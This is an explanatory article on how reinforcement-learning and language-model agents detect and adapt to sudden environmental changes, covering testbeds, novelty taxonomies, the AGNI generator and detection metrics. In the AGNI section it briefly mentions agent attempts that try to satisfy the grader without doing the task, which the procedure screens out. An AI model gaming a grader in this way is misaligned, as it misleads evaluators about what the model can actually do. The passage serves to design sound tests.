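# Novelty detection and adaptation in reinforcement-learning agents: comparing heuristic, offline, online and adaptive agents under unexpected change

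## Unexpected change and the four kinds of agent

Novelty detection and adaptation is the study of how artificial agents respond to sudden, lasting and unannounced changes in their environment. Researchers give an agent a series of ordinary tasks, alter the environment partway through, and record whether the agent reports the change and whether its performance recovers. Some agents follow rules that a programmer wrote, some run a neural network that has stopped learning, some keep learning, and some have a separate component for repairing their own behaviour. Comparing them is hard, partly because researchers use several of the main terms ("novelty", "offline", "adaptive") in more than one sense.

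*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) includes a small example of unexpected change. A simulated agent moves through a grid of squares containing a yellow key, a blue key, and a locked door between the agent and a green goal square. During training, the yellow key opens the door. Then, at some point, the yellow key stops working and the blue key opens the door instead. Nothing looks different, so the agent can discover the change only by trying the door.

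### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. The agent is the part that makes decisions, and everything else is the environment, including the agent's own body and sensors. At each step the environment is in some state, which might include where the agent stands, what it carries and whether the door is open. The agent picks an action, such as stepping forward or picking up a key. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. In the grid, the reward could be 1 for reaching the green square and 0 otherwise.

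The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, writes as

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{P} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward function, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. Some works, including *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023), add a fifth element, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

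A policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state. A good policy earns a high return, meaning the discounted sum of future rewards:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 adds about 0.39 to the return from the start if it arrives on the tenth step and about 0.14 if it arrives on the twentieth, so shorter routes to the reward give higher returns. The value function $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ under its policy. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. An agent with an accurate Q-function for the best policy can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value.

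Q-learning, one of the basic training methods, estimates those values from experience. After each step the agent corrects its old estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and the new one from the latest step, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in each update. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values.

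All of this assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{R}$ stay the same over time. Once the keys have swapped roles, the agent's Q-values are correct only for the old environment.

### Novelty as a change from one process to another

Balloch and colleagues treat a novelty as a transformation of one process, $M$, into another, $M'$. In principle any element may differ. A new kind of object adds states, a new tool adds actions, a slippery floor alters the transitions and a new scoring rule alters the rewards. The key swap touches only $\mathcal{P}$. Trying the door with the yellow key used to succeed with probability 1 and now succeeds with probability 0, and the blue key has gone the other way. The states, actions and rewards are what they were, yet the best policy is different. (NovGrid itself keeps the number of actions, the size of the observations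 and the reward for the mission fixed, so it covers only part of what the definition allows.)

The idea of a transformation goes back at least to Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*. Langley's problem starts with an agent design, expertise that is good enough for some range of environments, and limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes have degraded performance. The agent has to find when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance. Langley describes an environment by its layout in space and time, its structures, the processes that alter those structures, and the constraints on what can happen. A novelty transforms one or more of these. The key swap would probably count as a change of constraint, since it alters which objects the process of unlocking applies to.

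Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, start from experience instead. They keep apart the world, the observations that reach the agent, and the agent's internal state. A world state $\check{w}$ is novel if it is sufficiently unlike every state so far:

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D(w, \check{w}) > \delta$$

$E_{t-1}$ is the record of world states up to that time, $D$ is a task-dependent measure of dissimilarity, and $\delta$ is a threshold. The same test applied to observations defines "observation novelty". "Agent novelty" occurs when the agent cannot match an input to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a state reserved for novel inputs. In the grid, the world becomes novel when the swap happens, the observations become novel when the agent first tries the door and fails, and a simple agent may never detect any novelty.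 Boult and colleagues also define regret, the extra loss from the agent's action compared with the best one, because a large change may not add to the agent's loss.

Defining novelty by an agent's experience has a serious drawback when comparing agents. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, point out that two agents then face the "same" novelty only if their earlier experience was identical. An agent that had already seen blue keys open doors would face no novelty in the grid, while an agent that hadn't would. They therefore define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is in them. They also separate changes to the dynamics (the key swap) from changes to the process that generates the tasks (keys that now start in a different room). This definition seems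 right for comparisons because every agent gets the same $M$ and the same $M'$, though the evaluator still has to check that none of them trained on $M'$. The definition from Boult and colleagues is more useful afterwards, for working out why a particular agent missed the change.

Not every surprise is a novelty in this sense. The yellow key might jam once and work the next time, which is a one-off anomaly. Boult and colleagues describe a transmission glitch that corrupts the image of a familiar scene, making the observation new even though the world has not changed. Or the lock might wear, so that the yellow key works 95 per cent of the time, later 90 per cent, and so on. This gradual drift has no single moment from which to measure detection delay. Langley assumes that changes are reasonably stable once they have happened, and requires the agent to update faster than the environment changes.

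An agent cannot at first tell an anomaly from a novelty. Suppose the yellow key normally jams one time in twenty. A single failure is then weak evidence that anything has changed, and an agent that changes its behaviour in response may discard a policy that still works. If the jams are independent, three failures in a row would happen by chance only once in 8,000 tries. Waiting for more failures therefore makes the agent more certain, but each further attempt takes time.

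Continual learning, in which an agent learns a series of tasks, is closely related to novelty adaptation. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) write in *Introduction to open-world AI* that the change in continual learning is typically more gradual. Balloch and colleagues note that continual learning tests a model on its earlier tasks as well as the current one, while only performance in the current environment counts in novelty adaptation. An agent adapting to novelty is not penalized for forgetting that the yellow key once worked.

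### What each kind of agent does next

Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) compared heuristic, offline, online and adaptive agents in *NovPhy*, a testbed built on the video game Angry Birds. Each kind would respond differently to the swapped keys.

A heuristic agent follows rules its developers wrote, so whether it can handle an unexpected change depends on those rules. If a different key now opens the door, the rule "fetch the yellow key and open the door" will always fail, while "try each key until the door opens" takes a few extra steps but succeeds, even though the agent has learned nothing.

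An offline agent has a trained policy that no longer updates. In NovPhy these agents always take the action with the highest Q-value. Such an agent would carry the yellow key to the door and try to open it. The door would stay shut and the state would be unchanged, so the agent would repeat the action until the task ended.

An online agent starts out just as badly but goes on updating its network. The delay before it changes its behaviour can be calculated for the simplest case, an agent with a table of Q-values that always takes the action with the highest value. Each failed attempt to open the door brings no reward and leaves the state unchanged, so the update multiplies the value of trying the door by $1 - \alpha(1 - \gamma)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that factor is 0.99. If the next-best action has 80 per cent of the door's value, the agent needs 23 failures before it tries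 that action, and it must still learn to use the blue key. Real agents add some random exploration for this reason. Balloch found that PPO, a widely used training algorithm, eventually recovered on the key-and-door task, though later than two agents that also learned a model of the environment.

An adaptive agent has a dedicated mechanism that finds where the old behaviour fails and replaces it there. In the grid, it would identify the situation of standing at the door with the yellow key and search for something else to do. It would keep the rest of the old policy, including the walk from the door to the goal. This should make adaptation faster, because most of what the agent learned before the change still applies.

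"Offline reinforcement learning" normally means training from a fixed dataset, without interacting with the environment. NovPhy calls an agent offline if its policy is frozen during the test, even if it learned entirely by interaction. Balloch uses "offline" for taking a deployed agent out of service to retrain it. "Frozen" is therefore a less ambiguous term for NovPhy's offline agents.

"Adaptive" has no agreed boundary at all. An online agent adapts, in the ordinary sense of the word. NovPhy's own adaptive group includes Naive Adapt, which shoots at pigs by a fixed rule until the change and then searches through combinations of target, trajectory and delay until one works. Other researchers mean something different again:

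- HYDRA, which Mohan and colleagues describe in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023), is a planner. It checks events against its expectations and revises its model of the environment when the two diverge.
- Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, combine planning with learning. When the agent cannot carry out a step of its plan, it learns a new way to execute that step and then returns to planning.

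These systems change different things (a list of tried actions, a model, a single skill), so a result for one "adaptive" agent is poor evidence about another. A useful comparison would state what each agent can change and when.

### Detecting and adapting are separate abilities

Detection means reporting that a change has occurred, and adaptation means recovering performance afterwards. In some designs detection is a step towards adaptation, but either can occur without the other.

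Gamage and colleagues report a clear case of detection without adaptation. Datalab, a rule-following agent from an Angry Birds competition, faced tasks in which gravity suddenly pulled upwards. It detected the change correctly in 44 per cent of trials, meaning that it raised no alarm before the change and at least one after. Its pass rate over the last half of the novel tasks was zero. The detector monitored the pass rate for a shift, so it was detecting the agent's own failure, and Datalab's rules had no way to use that information. An equivalent agent in the grid would count its failed attempts, raise a flag, and go back for the yellow key.

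People who played the same game showed the reverse case. In one set of tasks, an upward current of air grew stronger, and players could deal with it by slightly correcting their aim. Their success did not depend on whether they had reported a change. Gamage and colleagues found such independence in only this one of 40 combinations of novelty and physical scenario, but people detected nearly every change in the others, which leaves few undetected trials to compare. Holder and colleagues also concluded, from a larger body of tests on machines, that performance after a change does not directly depend on accurate detection. Similarly, an online agent in the grid can end up using the blue key without ever computing whether anything has changed.

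Some agents can perform well after a change without detecting it or adapting to it. Boult and colleagues built an agent for CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright by moving left or right. The agent chose each push by simulating one step ahead, with fixed values for gravity and pole length. When they changed the real values within reasonable limits, the agent did just as well, even though its simulations were wrong. It did worse when a steady sideways force acted on the cart. Researchers call an agent robust if it continues to perform well without changing. On a performance chart, a robust agent can look like one that adapted instantly, so telling them apart requires checking whether the agent's behaviour or internal model changed.

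### Where this kind of evaluation came from

Much of the method, and many of the sources above, trace back to one programme, Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced it in February 2019 in *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019). The programme manager, Ted Senator, explained its aim this way: "Imagine if the rules for chess were changed mid-game" (also quoted in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA introduces SAIL-ON program*). Work began that November, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), and finished in 2023.

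DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to test them, and put a firewall between the two groups. Holder and colleagues explain that in earlier work the person who designed the agent had often designed the test as well, so the "unexpected" changes were not really unexpected. The programme also required each agent to work in several domains, which makes it harder to succeed by preparing for one game. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, credits SAIL-ON with introducing this class of problem, and notes that an agent's initial expertise may be handcrafted or learned. This is why rule-following agents and neural networks can be tested in the same trials.

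By 2025 Holder and colleagues were defining open-world AI by sudden, unannounced changes that degrade an agent's performance, under conditions that the designers did not anticipate or the training data did not cover. The agent must recover by itself, with limited time and experience. This definition is narrower than the transformation from $M$ to $M'$. An agent that needs millions of further attempts to learn about the blue key has not solved the problem as they define it. If the door stopped needing a key, an agent that still fetched one would miss a shorter route but perform as well as before. Their definition would exclude this change because it does not degrade performance.

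## Choosing the changes to test

An agent that copes with a swapped key may still fail when gravity changes, so an evaluator needs changes of several kinds. The SAIL-ON teams worked from a checklist of eight levels, which Doctor, Task and colleagues, in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, define in terms of new classes, attributes or representations. The object level, for instance, includes a new kind of object, a new property of a familiar object and a new way of displaying it. Gamage and colleagues built one Angry Birds example for each level:

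| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act by themselves | A pig or block has a new colour |
| Agents | Things that do | A fan appears and blows objects to the right |
| Actions | How other agents behave | An existing upward air current grows stronger |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | Round wooden blocks repel each other and attract other objects |
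| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | The slingshot moves from the left side to the right |
| Environments | Conditions that apply everywhere | Gravity pulls upwards |
| Goals | What other agents try to achieve | The air current pushes objects down instead of up |
| Events | Series of changes that no agent directly causes | A storm starts after the first bird dies |

The air current appears twice because NovPhy treats it as an agent with a goal. Doctor and colleagues list relations before interactions and call the sixth level "rules", so it is safer to refer to levels by name than by number. SAIL-ON graded difficulty separately from the levels, as easy, medium or hard.

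The categories overlap. The swapped keys could count as new attributes of two objects, or as a new interaction between keys and a door. "Actions" is probably the most confusing label, because the definition covers only the behaviour of other agents. *NovelGridworlds* (Goel, Tatiya and colleagues) uses "action novelty" for a change to the tested agent's own actions, such as a "turn left" command that now moves it forward. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) extends the "actions" category to include the player's pushes in CartPole. An evaluator who wants to test remapped controls should list them separately.

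Testing each of the eight levels only once gives weak evidence, since an agent might handle upward gravity when it has to roll an object but not when it has to drop one. Gamage and colleagues therefore combined every novelty with five physical scenarios: hitting a target with one force, hitting it with several, rolling, falling and sliding. An evaluator can average results from the 40 combinations over scenarios to see which novelties an agent handles poorly, or over novelties to see which scenarios it handles poorly.

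### Changes that help, hurt or do neither

A bonus makes the task easier, a hazard makes it harder, and a neutral change doesn't affect its difficulty. NovelGridworlds, where an agent gathers materials on a grid and crafts a bow or a pogo stick, has all three under the names "beneficial", "detrimental" and "irrelevant". For example, a new ability to jump two squares is a bonus, a fence around the materials is a hazard, and a useless spring on the ground is neutral.

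Adding the same object can produce changes in different groups. In NovelGridworlds, a new axe doubles the material the agent gets from whatever it breaks. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a later crafting environment, also adds an axe, but there the agent can no longer break trees without it.

Two similar changes to Monopoly can affect play differently. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes GNOME, a simulator that alters the game's rules and board. A player must normally own every property of one colour before building houses on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, form a colour group of two. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, each property becomes its own group and its owner can build immediately, which helps a player who exploits the change and puts the others at risk.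 If both turn lime green, they remain a group and the old strategy still works.

Bonuses are worth including because some agents look for new behaviour only when something goes wrong. NovelGym has a chest that supplies every ingredient for the pogo stick at once. Its hybrid agents, which build on RAPid-Learn, start learning when a step of their plan fails. The chest made no step fail, so they never started. Goel and colleagues gave these agents no post-change scores for the chest, reasoning that it was not a novelty for them. This fits their definition of novelty as relative to the agent, but it leaves a real difference between the agents out of the results. The ordinary learning agents kept training, maintained their near-perfect success rate and became slightly faster. Success rates alone would not show this improvement, so a test that includes bonuses also has to record time or resources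 used.

Neutral changes test for the opposite fault, reacting when no reaction is needed. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle's planner, which its developers had built in a simulator where any change in the sensor readings reflected a meaningful change in the world. At sea, many different readings can correspond to the same situation. A planner that doesn't allow for this keeps finding discrepancies and replanning, and the vehicle may freeze or drift off course. The developers had to simplify the sensor data before the vehicle could work in open water.

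NovelGym's term "nuisance" is narrower than "neutral" and refers to a change that affects neither the agent's task nor its representation of the world. The useless spring would not be a nuisance change for an agent that sees it and has to represent it. An agent can't be expected to detect a nuisance change, so missing one should not count against it.

### Making the change unavoidable

A hazard tests adaptation only if the agent has to deal with it. If a fence surrounds one tree while another stands free, the agent can finish the task without touching the fence. To prevent such detours, Gamage and colleagues divide each solution into the immediate effect of the agent's action, the events that follow, and the final contact that completes the task, and they require the novelty to affect at least one of these. In their bowling example, the player throws the ball, the ball rolls, and the ball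 hits the pins. A slippery lane meets the requirement because every successful throw has to cross it.

They also require the solution path to differ before and after the change. A solution path is the sequence of physical interactions, including the objects involved, that leads from the agent's action to success. Without this requirement, an agent could pass the novel tasks by acting as it did before the change, and the evaluator might mistake robustness for adaptation.

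Gamage and colleagues built each pair of tasks by designing the novel version by hand, removing the novelty, and then adjusting the result until it was solvable in the normal game by a different path. The two versions can therefore differ in layout as well as in the novelty, so some of an agent's difficulty after the change may come from the new layout. The swapped keys avoid this problem because they make the old path fail without moving anything in the grid.

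A larger drawback, which Gamage and colleagues acknowledge, is that detection becomes trivial. If the usual solution always stops working, an agent can detect the novelty without knowing what has changed, as Datalab did, by noticing that its own pass rate has fallen.

Testing detection properly would take separate trials in which the same solution path works before and after the change. Gamage and colleagues left these out because adaptation was their main interest. An evaluator who added them would have to confirm, perhaps by running a frozen agent, that the pass rate stays level across the change. The agent would also need some way to observe the difference. In NovPhy's rolling tasks, for example, the agent has to roll a new pink object. A detection trial could put the same object off to one side, where it has no effect on the shot. Kejriwal and Thomas mention a subtler possibility, a heavily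 biased die. Every single roll looks normal, and only the frequencies over many rolls give the change away. (A biased die could also affect who wins, so it would need the same check on performance.)

### Checking that the task can still be solved

Sampling a parameter's values from a wide range is the easiest way to produce many changes, but it works badly. For example, normal gravity in CartPole, the pole-balancing task, is 9.8. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, cite earlier work in which performance dropped only when gravity exceeded 180, more than 18 times the normal value. They expect the task to become nearly impossible at still higher values. If an evaluator sampled gravity evenly between 0 and 360, about half the samples would have little effect on performance. Widening the range would reduce that share, but it would add more tasks that no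 agent could pass.

Harmless changes and impossible changes both hide differences between agents. If half the changes are harmless and a quarter are impossible, the agents can differ only on the remaining quarter. A gap of 40 percentage points on those changes shrinks to 10 points in the overall average.

The direction of a change matters too. Pereyda and Holder note that an agent trained under high gravity can handle low gravity, but not the reverse. If a test only lowered gravity, every agent might appear robust.

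Rule changes can break a task in less obvious ways. In one Monopoly variant, Kejriwal and Thomas turned every property green except Boardwalk and Park Place. Different players usually ended up owning those two, and neither would sell. Every player still collected $200 per lap, and the game tended to go on forever.

The remedy is to check each change before using it: the old solution should fail and some new solution should succeed. For the swapped keys, this means running one script that fetches the yellow key and another that fetches the blue one. In September 2026, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, introduced a system that automates the whole procedure, called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). It produces changes for terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each task consists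 of an instruction, an environment $E$ and a grader $G$, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. AGNI changes the environment to $E'$ and leaves the instruction and the success criterion alone. It works as follows:

1. A solver model attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task unless at least one attempt succeeds, because a score of zero cannot fall any further.
2. An analyser model compares the attempts with a reference solution $S$ and lists what they took for granted, such as permission to write to a folder. It sorts these assumptions into four groups: what the agent observes (perception), how it can act (control), what it may do (constraints) and how the environment responds (dynamics).
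3. Another model proposes five changes for each relevant group and rates how practical each would be and how much it should alter the agent's behaviour. AGNI removes near-duplicates and weak candidates.
4. A model builds the changed environment and writes an adapted reference solution $S'$. If something doesn't run, it gets one chance to repair it.
5. AGNI runs both reference solutions in the changed environment and keeps the change only if

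$$G(S', E') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad G(S, E') = 0$$

6. The solver attempts the changed task eight times without being told about the change, and at least one attempt must succeed.
7. Models read through those attempts. Every successful one must show the agent adapting to the change. AGNI rejects the change if any attempt, even an unsuccessful one, tries to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

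Running the two reference solutions is not enough, because the old one is only one way of doing the task. Even if it fails, another familiar method might avoid the change. The later attempts are meant to reveal such workarounds.

In one of the resulting tasks, the agent has to start a server in the background. Successful attempts on the original task used the standard command nohup. AGNI added a script with the same name that runs instead and does not launch the server. The agent can still solve the task, because the server starts normally without nohup and the original command is still on the machine. In another task, the agent has to count the log file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". AGNI stored the files in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search returns zero. This looks like a valid answer, whereas the blocked command produces an error message.

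Singh and colleagues used AGNI to make 4,000 pairs of original and changed tasks for training and 345 for evaluation. They chose the evaluation pairs to span a range of task difficulty, added difficulty and realism. Although all the models inside AGNI were GPT-5.5, the changes apparently disrupt more than that model's habits, since across seven models at least 90.7 per cent of attempts ran into the changed component.

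The choice of solver limits how hard the changes can be. If GPT-5.5 fails all eight attempts, AGNI discards the change, even though a better agent might have solved the changed task. Testing a stronger agent would therefore require a stronger solver. Because the old solution has to fail, AGNI can produce only hazards. Bonuses and neutral changes would need different checks.

The same procedure should also work for reinforcement learning. The evaluator can run the frozen agent in the changed environment to confirm that it fails, then write or train a solution there. A working solution shows that the task can be solved, but not that an agent could find the solution within the trial. Gamage and colleagues had people play their novel tasks partly to show that adapting to them was possible.

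### Keeping the changes secret

If developers expect extra dice in Monopoly, they can write a rule for them, and the test then measures their preparation instead of the agent's response. Kejriwal and Thomas therefore keep their evaluation generator private, but publish the simulator and an example generator with other novelties so that teams can practise.

The private library holds about 45 to 50 novelties. Kejriwal and Thomas occasionally release a few used ones, which helps teams improve before they face the rest. A change may also vary within a tournament. For example, the simulator can randomly choose to use three, four or five dice at the start of each game, so an agent can't learn just one new setting.

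Even if the changes are kept secret, evaluators still have to trust the teams, because an agent might spot a change from some trace in the software, such as an unfamiliar name in the game data, without understanding anything about the game. Kejriwal and Thomas rely on teams to act in good faith and use only their agent's prior model of the game and what a player could observe. They also run each agent before the formal evaluation to make sure it doesn't crash, since a crash wouldn't show how well the agent adapts.

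When the changes are kept hidden, other laboratories can test their agents on the example generator but can't reproduce the evaluation behind the official scores. They also can't check whether the hidden changes were solvable or favoured one kind of agent. Releasing the changes would solve both problems, but they would no longer be unexpected in later tests.

Pereyda and Holder's team built CartPole3D, a three-dimensional version of CartPole with 16 kinds of change, each in an easy, medium and hard form. They hid the changes from four outside teams until after the evaluation, then made the generator public. This seems the better arrangement for a single comparison, because anyone can now check the original results. However, a new agent's score on the same changes is weaker evidence, because its developers could have prepared for them.

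A system like AGNI partly solves this problem, because evaluators can publish the procedure and generate new changes for each round. But the rounds would not be identical. Singh and colleagues warn that exact results may vary because the models' outputs are partly random and the companies hosting the models can alter the models.

### What the main test environments can vary

The choice of environment limits which changes are possible at all:

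| Environment | Task | What an evaluator can vary |
|---|---|---|
| NovGrid | Reach a goal on a grid, for example with keys and doors | How objects work, with the number of actions, observation size and mission reward fixed |
| NovelGridworlds | Gather materials and craft an item | Objects, their attributes and the agent's own actions: 12 changes in each of four tasks |
| NovelGym | Craft an item in a grid with traders and rivals | Layout, objects, recipes, actions, dynamics and action costs, alone or combined |
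| Science Birds | Angry Birds | Objects, physics, other agents and events |
| Monopoly (GNOME) | Win a four-player board game | Dice, colours, prices, rents and board layout |

Gamage and colleagues place NovGrid's novelties in the first two levels of the hierarchy and those of NovelGridworlds and Monopoly in the first three. They used Science Birds to cover all eight levels.

A grid allows precise changes, such as altering only the effect of one key, which makes it easier to work out why an agent failed. NovelGym is probably the most convenient grid for comparing different kinds of agent, since it supports planners, learning agents and hybrids. Science Birds is better for physical changes, but each action is a single shot, and the agent can't correct the bird's course after launch.

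Monopoly adds luck and opponents, so evaluators have to run many games to get a reliable win rate, and the result can depend on the other players. Kejriwal and Thomas found that one of their rule-following agents did worse on average when a second copy of it was in the game. An evaluator should therefore keep the same opponents before and after the change.

### Measuring how complex an environment is

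A pass rate of 60 per cent in one environment is hard to compare with 60 per cent in another when the environments differ this much. Doctor and colleagues have proposed a framework for putting environments on a common scale. It separates complexity, which describes the whole space of possibilities, from difficulty, which is the challenge a particular novelty poses. Three properties contribute to complexity. Dimensionality is the number of possible states and actions, sparsity is the rarity of paths that lead to success, and heterogeneity (later called "diversity") is how much situations differ in what they require.

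They also distinguish the complexity of the environment from the complexity of the task's solutions. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex, but if the boulder blocks a wrong turning, the task becomes simpler. Counting new elements is therefore a poor way to judge how much harder a change makes the task.

Pereyda and Holder reduce complexity to a single number, using the size of the smallest policy that can reach each score:

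$$C(\mu) = \int_{V_{\min}}^{V_{\max}} \mathrm{size}\left(\pi_{\min}^{V}\right) dV$$

Here $\mu$ is the environment, $V$ is a score and $\pi_{\min}^{V}$ is the smallest policy that achieves it. The smallest policy can't be found directly, so it is estimated by training many neural networks of random sizes, dividing the range of scores into 30 bands and taking the smallest network in each band. When CartPole's gravity was raised from 180 to 360, this measure increased. Entropy, a common alternative that measures how varied the agent's observations are, decreased even though the task was getting harder.

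They also measure how dissimilar two environments are by training networks on mixtures of the two and comparing the scores with a straight-line average of the scores on each alone. A large gap suggests that the environments require different skills. When they applied this measure to CartPole3D, four or five dimensions accounted for most of the variation among the 16 changes, so a long list of changes may contain far fewer distinct tests than it appears to.

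Both numbers depend on which networks the researchers sample, and several outliers in the complexity results came from sampling too few. A more basic limitation is that the complexity measure uses networks trained in the changed environment from the start, so it estimates how hard that environment is to learn, not how hard it is to adapt to after learning another one. The grid with swapped keys is exactly as complex as the original because only the colours have swapped, but an agent that has learned to use only the yellow key will fail there every time.

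## Running the trials and scoring them

Once the changes are ready, the evaluator needs a procedure that gives every agent the same opportunity to notice them and recover. Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, describe one that works in any domain, and NovPhy follows the same steps:

1. The evaluator trains the agent on normal tasks only. (Agents that follow written rules skip this step.)
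2. The agent attempts a series of normal tasks, once each and in a fixed order. It doesn't know how many there will be.
3. The environment changes, and every later task in the trial is novel.
4. After the last task, the evaluator resets the agent to its original state and starts the next trial.

After each task, the evaluator records the result and the agent's estimated probability that a change has occurred. The agent also declares a threshold, and any estimate above it counts as an alarm. The Monopoly evaluations used a yes-or-no signal instead.

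The number of normal tasks before the novelty has to vary between trials. If every trial began with exactly 20, an agent could get a perfect detection score by counting to 20 and reporting a novelty on the next task, without looking at the game. Resetting the agent between trials is just as important. An agent may learn without limit within a trial, but if it remembered the blue key from one trial to the next, the key would no longer be a novelty in the second.

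Gamage and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of novelty and scenario, with 1 to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 novel ones in each trial. Pinto and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of 18 changes to Angry Birds, with 10 to 20 normal tasks and 100 novel ones per trial. These samples are fairly small. If an agent's true detection rate is 40 per cent, an estimate from 40 trials has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a 10-point gap between two agents may be due to chance. Dice add more luck in Monopoly, for which *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports at least 600 trials of 100 games each, spread over more than 60 novelties.

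The length of the novel phase determines what kind of adaptation can succeed. NovGrid changes the environment partway through one long training run, and its example agent needed about 300,000 further steps to recover. NovelGym lets the agent train in the changed environment until its performance meets a convergence criterion before measuring the result. Both designs test whether an agent can recover eventually, while a trial with 40 novel tasks tests whether it can recover quickly. An agent could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other.

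### What to tell the agent

In the informed condition, the evaluator tells the agent when the change occurs and measures only adaptation. In the uninformed condition, the agent must detect the change itself, and the evaluator measures both detection and adaptation. Pinto and colleagues assume that even an uninformed agent knows there will be exactly one change per trial, something a household robot would not know.

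The informed condition tests only the repair mechanism, so a better detector would not fix a failure there. The uninformed condition is closer to real use, but a poor result is harder to explain because the agent may have missed the change, discarded a working policy after a false alarm, or detected the change and repaired itself badly. Running the same agent in both conditions would show how much performance it loses by not being told when the change occurs.

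NovPhy's results can't be used for this comparison because Gamage and colleagues told all seven learning agents about the change and none of the rule-following ones. The online agents started updating their networks after the change, so their scores probably overstate how well they would do without being told.

An evaluator can also tell the agent what has changed. Singh and colleagues did this with terminal agents, adding a description of the change to the instruction but no advice on how to deal with it. They compare three pass rates: $P_{\text{base}}$ on the original task, $P_{\text{novel}}$ on the changed task and $P_{\text{disc}}$ on the changed task with the change disclosed. From these they calculate an adaptation gap, a disclosure gain and a recovery fraction:

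$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}$$

If an agent passes 90 per cent of the original tasks, 60 per cent of the changed ones, and 80 per cent of the changed ones when told about the change, the gap is 30 points and disclosure recovers two thirds of it. Singh and colleagues found an average recovery of 71.7 per cent, with individual models between 59.2 and 82.1 per cent. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover and diagnose the change during the task, and the rest from the difficulty of coping with a change the agent already knew about.

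The adaptation gap is a poor way to rank agents of different ability, because an agent with a low success rate can't fall by many points. On one set of tasks, the models Kimi-2.6 and Mistral-Large-3 had similar gaps of 12.4 and 14.3 points. But Kimi-2.6's success rate fell by about a sixth, from 73.8 to 61.4 per cent, while Mistral-Large-3's fell by about two thirds, from 21.1 to 6.9 per cent.

### Scoring detection

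Alarms can be scored like the output of a classifier. An alarm is a true positive on a novel task and a false positive on a normal one. Accuracy is the share of tasks that the agent labels correctly. Precision is the share of alarms that fall on novel tasks, recall is the share of novel tasks with an alarm, and F1 combines them as $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$.

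These measures can give a high score to an agent that detects nothing. In a trial with 15 normal tasks followed by 100 novel ones, an agent that reports novelty from the first task onward labels 100 of the 115 tasks correctly, for an accuracy of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.93. An agent that raises no false alarms but detects the change 50 tasks late has an accuracy of 0.57 and an F1 of 0.67. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on normal and novel tasks, ranks the second agent higher. But it gives 0.5 both to an agent that always reports novelty and to one that never does.

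Pinto and colleagues therefore score whole trials. With $FP_t$ false positives and $TP_t$ true positives in trial $t$, and a set $T$ of trials, the share of correctly detected trials (CDT) and the share of wrongly detected trials (WDT) are

$$\mathrm{CDT} = \frac{\left|\{t \in T : FP_t = 0 \text{ and } TP_t > 0\}\right|}{|T|}, \qquad \mathrm{WDT} = \frac{\left|\{t \in T : FP_t > 0\}\right|}{|T|}$$

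In the remaining trials, the agent never reported a novelty. A single false alarm counts against a trial as much as ten would, which seems reasonable because the agent may already have abandoned its old policy after the first.

Some of Pinto and colleagues' results for two Angry Birds agents, A and B, show how far the two approaches can diverge:

| Agent and change | Accuracy | F1 | CDT | WDT | Delay in tasks |
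|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, change 15 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 8.83 |
| B, change 15 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 8.32 |
| A, change 1 | 0.16 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.10 | none |
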